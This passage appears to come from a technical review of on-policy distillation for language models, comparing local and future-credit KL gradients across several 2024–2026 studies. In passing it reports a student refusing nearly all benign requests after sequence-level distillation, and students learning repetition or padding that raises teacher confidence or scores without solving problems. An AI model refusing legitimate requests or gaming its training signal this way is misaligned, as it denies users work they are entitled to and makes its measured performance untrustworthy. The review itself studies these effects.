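On-policy distillation comes closer to the missing experiment than training with a task reward does. A student model writes responses, a teacher model gives its probability for each token, and training reduces the reverse KL from student to teacher. This KL penalty is the whole objective, so there is no reward to normalise, and $\beta$ only scales the gradient. The student also starts far from the teacher, which can give the future-KL term a strong signal from the first update. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts at the reference, where that term is mostly noise.

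A student with enough capacity converges to the teacher's distribution under either gradient, but for a much smaller student, the choice of gradient may also affect which distribution it converges to.

The split between local and future credit goes back to MiniLLM (Gu et al., 2024), one of the first on-policy distillation methods for language models, which minimises the sequence-level KL. According to *GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026), MiniLLM derived the return-to-go form of the gradient and then separated it into a single-step part and a long-term part. The single-step part is the local KL gradient, which can be computed exactly over the vocabulary, and the long-term part is the future-KL term.

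Strauss and colleagues cite MiniLLM for reports of repetition and overly short outputs. Fu and colleagues also saw repetition, but in runs with purely local credit, so the future-KL term cannot be its only cause.

### Sequence KL with a 70B teacher

Tang and Munos distilled the instruction-tuned 70B Llama 3.1 model into the 8B one. They used the same MATH problems and sample size as in their reinforcement-learning runs and tracked the sequence-level KL under five gradients.

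Two of the five came from token-level losses. The KL barely decreased with $k_3$, but it did decrease with the correct next-token gradient. The two losses had performed similarly in reinforcement learning, but the cap on the $k_3$ weight matters more when log-ratios are large.

The other three gradients include future credit. Multiplying the total log-ratio by the summed scores lowered the KL faster than the better token-level loss did. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, or dropping the log-ratios that precede each token, lowered the KL even faster.

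Unlike the reinforcement-learning studies, the comparison between the better token-level loss and the return-to-go estimator isolates the effect of future credit. The total log-ratio without a baseline is the noisiest of these estimators, yet it still beat the local gradient with only four samples. This limits the argument for leaving out future credit to reduce noise.

Two other explanations remain possible. A gradient that includes future credit is usually larger, and Tang and Munos do not say whether they tuned the learning rate separately for each version. The sequence-level KL is also a sum over tokens, so a student can lower it by producing shorter responses. If the next-token KL averages 0.1, cutting responses from 300 tokens to 200 lowers the total from 30 to 20 without improving any prediction. Tang and Munos report neither response lengths nor answer accuracy.

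### Closer to the teacher, further from the answer

Strauss and colleagues constructed a task in which sequence KL and task accuracy move in opposite directions for much of a training run. The student chooses A or B at each of $L$ levels of a binary tree, and only the all-A path is correct. The teacher chooses A with probability $1-\delta$ at the root and, if the first choice was A, at every later step. If the first choice was B, it chooses at random from then on. A student that initially chooses at random everywhere therefore already matches the teacher after a first B, but differs from it at every step after a first A.

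In one experiment they set $L=15$ and $\delta=0.0001$. At a prefix where the teacher prefers A, the next-token KL of the random student is

$$-\ln2-\tfrac12\ln\big(\delta(1-\delta)\big)\approx3.91.$$

Choosing A first leads to 14 such steps and a later divergence of about 54.8, while choosing B first leads to no such steps. At the root, the teacher prefers A by 9.2 in log-odds, so the local gradient pushes the student towards A. The sequence-level gradient also includes the later divergence, which outweighs this preference, so it pushes the student towards B.

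The table compares the starting student with two students that have changed only their first choice.

| Student | Sequence KL | Probability of the correct path |
|---|---|---|
| Random everywhere | 31.3 | 0.00003 |
| Always B first, then random | 9.2 | 0 |
| A first 99% of the time, then random | 54.3 | 0.00006 |

The student that has learned the wrong first token has the lowest sequence KL of the three, and the student that has learned the right first token has the highest, even though it only has to learn the remaining steps.

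Strauss and colleagues prove that this detour can make gradient descent on the sequence-level KL need a number of updates that grows exponentially in $L^2$ when $\delta=e^{-L}$ and the student has separate logits for every prefix. Under the same conditions, a token-level objective needs on the order of $L\ln L$ updates. The theorem uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowdown. As the theorem suggests, a Transformer they trained on the 15-level tree with the sequence-level objective first put nearly all its probability on B and recovered only after it had matched the teacher at later positions. In the earlier example with two teachers, future credit changed the optimum. With one teacher, it leaves the optimum unchanged but can make gradient descent take much longer to reach it.

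Strauss and colleagues found the same pull in a more realistic setting, where they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The teacher refused 17.5 per cent of the benign requests. Over three seeds, the student refused nearly all of them after sequence-level distillation, while token-level distillation moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's on both kinds of request. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal has begun. The over-refusal also occurred with a pair of Gemma 3 models.

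The pull towards agreement can help when it favours correct responses. If a problem has several solutions and the student already agrees with the teacher about how to finish one of them, the sequence-level gradient quickly raises the probability of starting that one. A token-level objective instead follows the teacher's preferred solution, which may be harder for the student to learn. Strauss and colleagues showed this on a modified tree and on an arithmetic task. So whether future credit improves accuracy depends on which continuations the two models already share.

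### The zero discount

Most distillation code omits future credit, according to Fu and colleagues. They cite, among other examples, a 2025 on-policy distillation post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post uses a discount factor of zero, so each token's advantage contains only its own log-ratio. This is the simplest choice, and its popularity is weak evidence of how a run with future credit would have turned out.

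Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, added future credit to a distillation recipe that already worked with a local loss. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as the student. At each position $t$, they summed the next-token KLs from $t$ to the end of the response, with weights $(\rho\lambda)^{j-t}$, where $\rho$ is a discount and $\lambda$ is the GAE parameter. They tried discounts of 0.9999, 0.999, 0.995 and 0.99, and none beat the local loss on AIME-24. At 0.999 and 0.995, the student's entropy collapsed and its accuracy fell severely.

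Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is noise from the hundreds of tokens that follow each early choice. They sampled only one response per prompt, so they could not use a leave-one-out baseline to reduce that noise. But if noise were the whole explanation, the runs with a discount of 0.9999 should have fared worst, because they extend credit furthest for a given $\lambda$. The distance also depends on $\lambda$ itself, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ even a discount of 0.9999 would extend credit over only about 20 tokens.

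It is also unclear whether these runs tested future credit at all. Liu and colleagues write the weighted sum as a loss, and they do not say whether the program used it as an advantage or differentiated it directly. Write $w=\rho\lambda$ and let $K(s_j)$ be the next-token KL at position $j$. Adding up the losses at all positions gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\ge t}w^{\,j-t}K(s_j)=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{1-w^{\,j}}{1-w}\,K(s_j).$$

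If the program differentiates this sum with the prefixes held fixed, it gets the ordinary local gradients, multiplied by weights that depend on position. For $w=0.99$ the weight is 1 at the first token, 63 at the hundredth and nearly 100 late in the response. This would only emphasise late tokens, without giving any token credit for its effect on the tokens after it. If the program used the sum as an advantage, the negative result is evidence against future credit, at least without a baseline.

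Fu and colleagues prefer token-level updates because of their variance bounds and the moving-point experiment, and they use these updates in all their large-model runs without testing that choice. They distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The student's accuracy began at 28.2 per cent, and distillation on sampled tokens raised it to 36.4. Masking special tokens that the two models format differently raised it to 40.7. Their own method compares the two models over the teacher's most probable tokens at each prefix, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to one. It reached 41.7 without masking.

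As in Zhang and Ba's search-engine runs, variants that all use local credit differ by several points.

### The pull towards short responses

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* that summing future log-ratios introduces length bias as well as high variance. Longer responses receive a larger expected penalty, as they do in reinforcement learning.

This bias can be far larger at the start of distillation than in reinforcement learning. Suppose the next-token KL averages 0.2 and a response would normally run for another 500 tokens. Continuing then adds an expected divergence of 100 over those tokens. Stopping in mid-sentence avoids this, and even if the teacher gives stopping a probability of one in ten billion, the log-probability is only −23. The sequence-level gradient would therefore favour stopping. How quickly the student learns to stop depends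 on how often it samples an early ending. The bias disappears once the student matches the teacher, because continuing then adds no divergence, but by that time the student may have produced truncated answers for a long stretch of training.

Xie and colleagues define the return at token $t$ as the token's own reward plus the mean, rather than the sum, of the rewards of the tokens after it. In the example, this reduces the future penalty for continuing from 100 to 0.2. They report that this return discourages responses that are too short or too long.

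Averaging also removes most of the future credit. If a token adds a total divergence of 2 over the next 500 tokens, its penalty is 2 under the full return and 0.004 under the averaged return. For long responses, the result is close to local credit unless a token changes the typical agreement throughout the rest of the response.

Xie and colleagues report an accuracy 25.84 percentage points above standard on-policy distillation on AIME24, with a 30B mixture-of-experts model as the teacher. Besides averaging the return, their method mixes the teacher's probabilities with the student's, so that no single token can receive an unbounded penalty. It also reuses samples for several updates and normalises advantages across all the tokens in a group of responses. Because the comparison combines all these changes, the gain cannot be attributed to the averaged return alone.

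### Teacher scores on unusual prefixes

The reliability of a token's future credit depends on how well the teacher judges the text that follows. Liu and colleagues tested that judgement by having a 32B teacher finish answers to AIME problems that a 1.5B student had begun. In their fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy fell from about 75 per cent after short prefixes and levelled off at 41 per cent after long ones, with the midpoint of the fall at about 7,400 tokens. After distillation, it levelled off at 23 per cent.

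These figures are only an indirect measure of the quality of the teacher's token scores, because a long prefix may contain mistakes that no teacher could repair. But the teacher's highest next-token probability fell along with its accuracy, and that probability stayed significantly higher when the teacher continued its own text. Fu and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the two models' log-probabilities varied more at later positions.

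Fu and colleagues describe a student that fell into a loop while the teacher kept giving high probability to each repeated token. Both models had learned that repeated text tends to continue. Local credit does not penalise the loop, because every token in it scores well. Full credit makes this worse by favouring the token that started the loop over one that would have led to real reasoning, where the models would have disagreed more.

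Teacher scores on later tokens still carry some information about correctness. Wang and colleagues cite a test by Li and colleagues in which a correct response had a higher average teacher score than an incorrect one about three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues also scored just the first part of each response, using 32 responses to each of 512 prompts. The link between score and correctness strengthened as they included more tokens, peaked between 1,500 and 3,000 tokens depending on the pair of models, and then weakened.

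Liu and colleagues use this kind of information over a very short horizon. Where the student is uncertain, they take its eight most probable tokens and measure how confident the teacher would be immediately after each one. A token gets a bonus if the teacher's confidence after it is high compared with the other candidates. This gives the token credit for the prefix it leads to, but the bonus doesn't estimate the future-KL term because it depends only on the teacher's confidence and not on how far the student disagrees with the teacher.

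Across six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the bonus raised average accuracy by 1.6 points for a 1.5B student and 2.6 points for a 7B student. The bonus gave the 1.5B student no advantage when responses were limited to 3,000 tokens, but at 39,000 tokens it raised the student's AIME-25 accuracy from 32.1 to 36.8 per cent, a gain of less than two of the 30 problems. When Liu and colleagues made the bonus ten times as large, the student learned to repeat itself, which raised the teacher's confidence but didn't help solve the problems.

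### Whole-response credit in GR-OPD

GR-OPD, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives every token in a response the same advantage. For each prompt the student writes eight responses. The score of response $i$ is a weighted average of its log-ratios with the sign reversed, so a higher score means closer agreement with the teacher:

$$S_i=-\frac{\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\delta_{i,t}}{\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}},\qquad A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S+\kappa\bar S}{\mathrm{std}(S)}.$$

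Here $\bar S$ is the group's mean score, and $\kappa$, which Wang and colleagues call $\lambda$, is the fraction of that mean that the advantage retains. They acknowledge that this method, with its averaging, normalisation and clipping, no longer gives the exact sequence-level gradient that a plain total would.

Training ran for 221 steps on mathematics problems, and accuracy is an average over six benchmarks. The local baseline used each token's raw log-ratio. Teachers marked "thinking" write out long reasoning before they answer.

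| Teacher | 1.7B student | Student before training | Local credit | GR-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | Base | 23.1 | 23.3 | 27.8 |
| 4B instruct | Instruct | 33.0 | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| 32B instruct | Instruct | 33.0 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| 4B instruct, thinking | Base | 23.1 | 8.4 | 29.6 |
| 32B instruct, thinking | Base | 23.1 | 10.1 | 24.5 |

GR-OPD scored higher with every pair of models, by as much as 21 points. The figures before training are only roughly comparable because they come from evaluations with other length limits, but the local baseline seems to have taught the students almost nothing. In the last two rows it collapsed, with responses growing towards the length limit while accuracy fell. Local credit did much better in the runs of Liu and colleagues, where it roughly doubled the 1.5B student's average accuracy, from 16.3 to 31.6 per cent. They also found training unstable when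 they distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, so the weak baseline may partly reflect the choice of models.

The baseline also lacks more than future credit, because it subtracts nothing from the log-ratios. A constant offset in the advantage would ordinarily average out, but Wang and colleagues average the loss within each response before averaging across responses. If $c$ is the offset and $T$ the length of the response, the offset contributes

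$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac cT\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\Big]=c\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\Big].$$

The teacher's scores are negative on average, because the expected log-ratio is a KL divergence. With $c$ negative, this term lowers the average of $1/T$, which lengthens the responses regardless of their content. The local baseline has such an offset, which could explain why its responses were so long.

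The experiments with $\kappa$ fit this explanation. In the two instruct pairings, retaining the full group mean made responses grow rapidly until accuracy collapsed, retaining half caused a slower decline, and retaining a quarter gave the best results. With the thinking 4B teacher, whose mean score was larger relative to the spread within a group, retaining even 15 per cent caused a decline. Wang and colleagues interpret the mean as pressure from the teacher that a student can absorb only in moderation. Dividing by length would produce a similar pattern without such pressure, but it does not explain why retaining a quarter worked better than retaining nothing.

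GR-OPD also discounts from the start of the response, whereas the discount that Fu and colleagues tested starts at the token receiving credit. At the default $\gamma=0.99$, the first 69 tokens carry half the weight in a long response's score, and the first 500 carry more than 99 per cent. Before training, the instruct student averaged about 1,700 tokens per response and the base student about 4,200. For most tokens, the advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute close to nothing on average. GR-OPD gives future credit within the first few hundred tokens and little systematic guidance after that. This window is much shorter than the 1,500 to 3,000 tokens over which the teacher's scores were most informative.

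With $\gamma=1$, training became unstable. Responses lengthened and accuracy eventually fell, even in a run that subtracted the whole group mean. The score is still an average over tokens, so this isn't a failure of the sequence-level objective. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with a mean log-ratio of 0.1, and the student adds 1,000 repetitive tokens with a mean of 0.01. The summed penalty rises from 100 to 110, so the sequence-level KL discourages the addition, but the average penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.055, so GR-OPD's score rewards it. Wang and colleagues suspect this kind of shortcut, and in one run with $\gamma=1$ they found that scores became more closely related to length and less to correctness.

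Wang and colleagues report their students' accuracy but not their sequence-level KL, so their results can't confirm or contradict the KL curves of Tang and Munos. They also list only one random seed. A fairer local baseline would subtract the prompt's average log-ratio from each token's log-ratio and divide every loss by the same fixed number of tokens. If GR-OPD still beat that baseline by ten points, future credit would be a much more likely cause.
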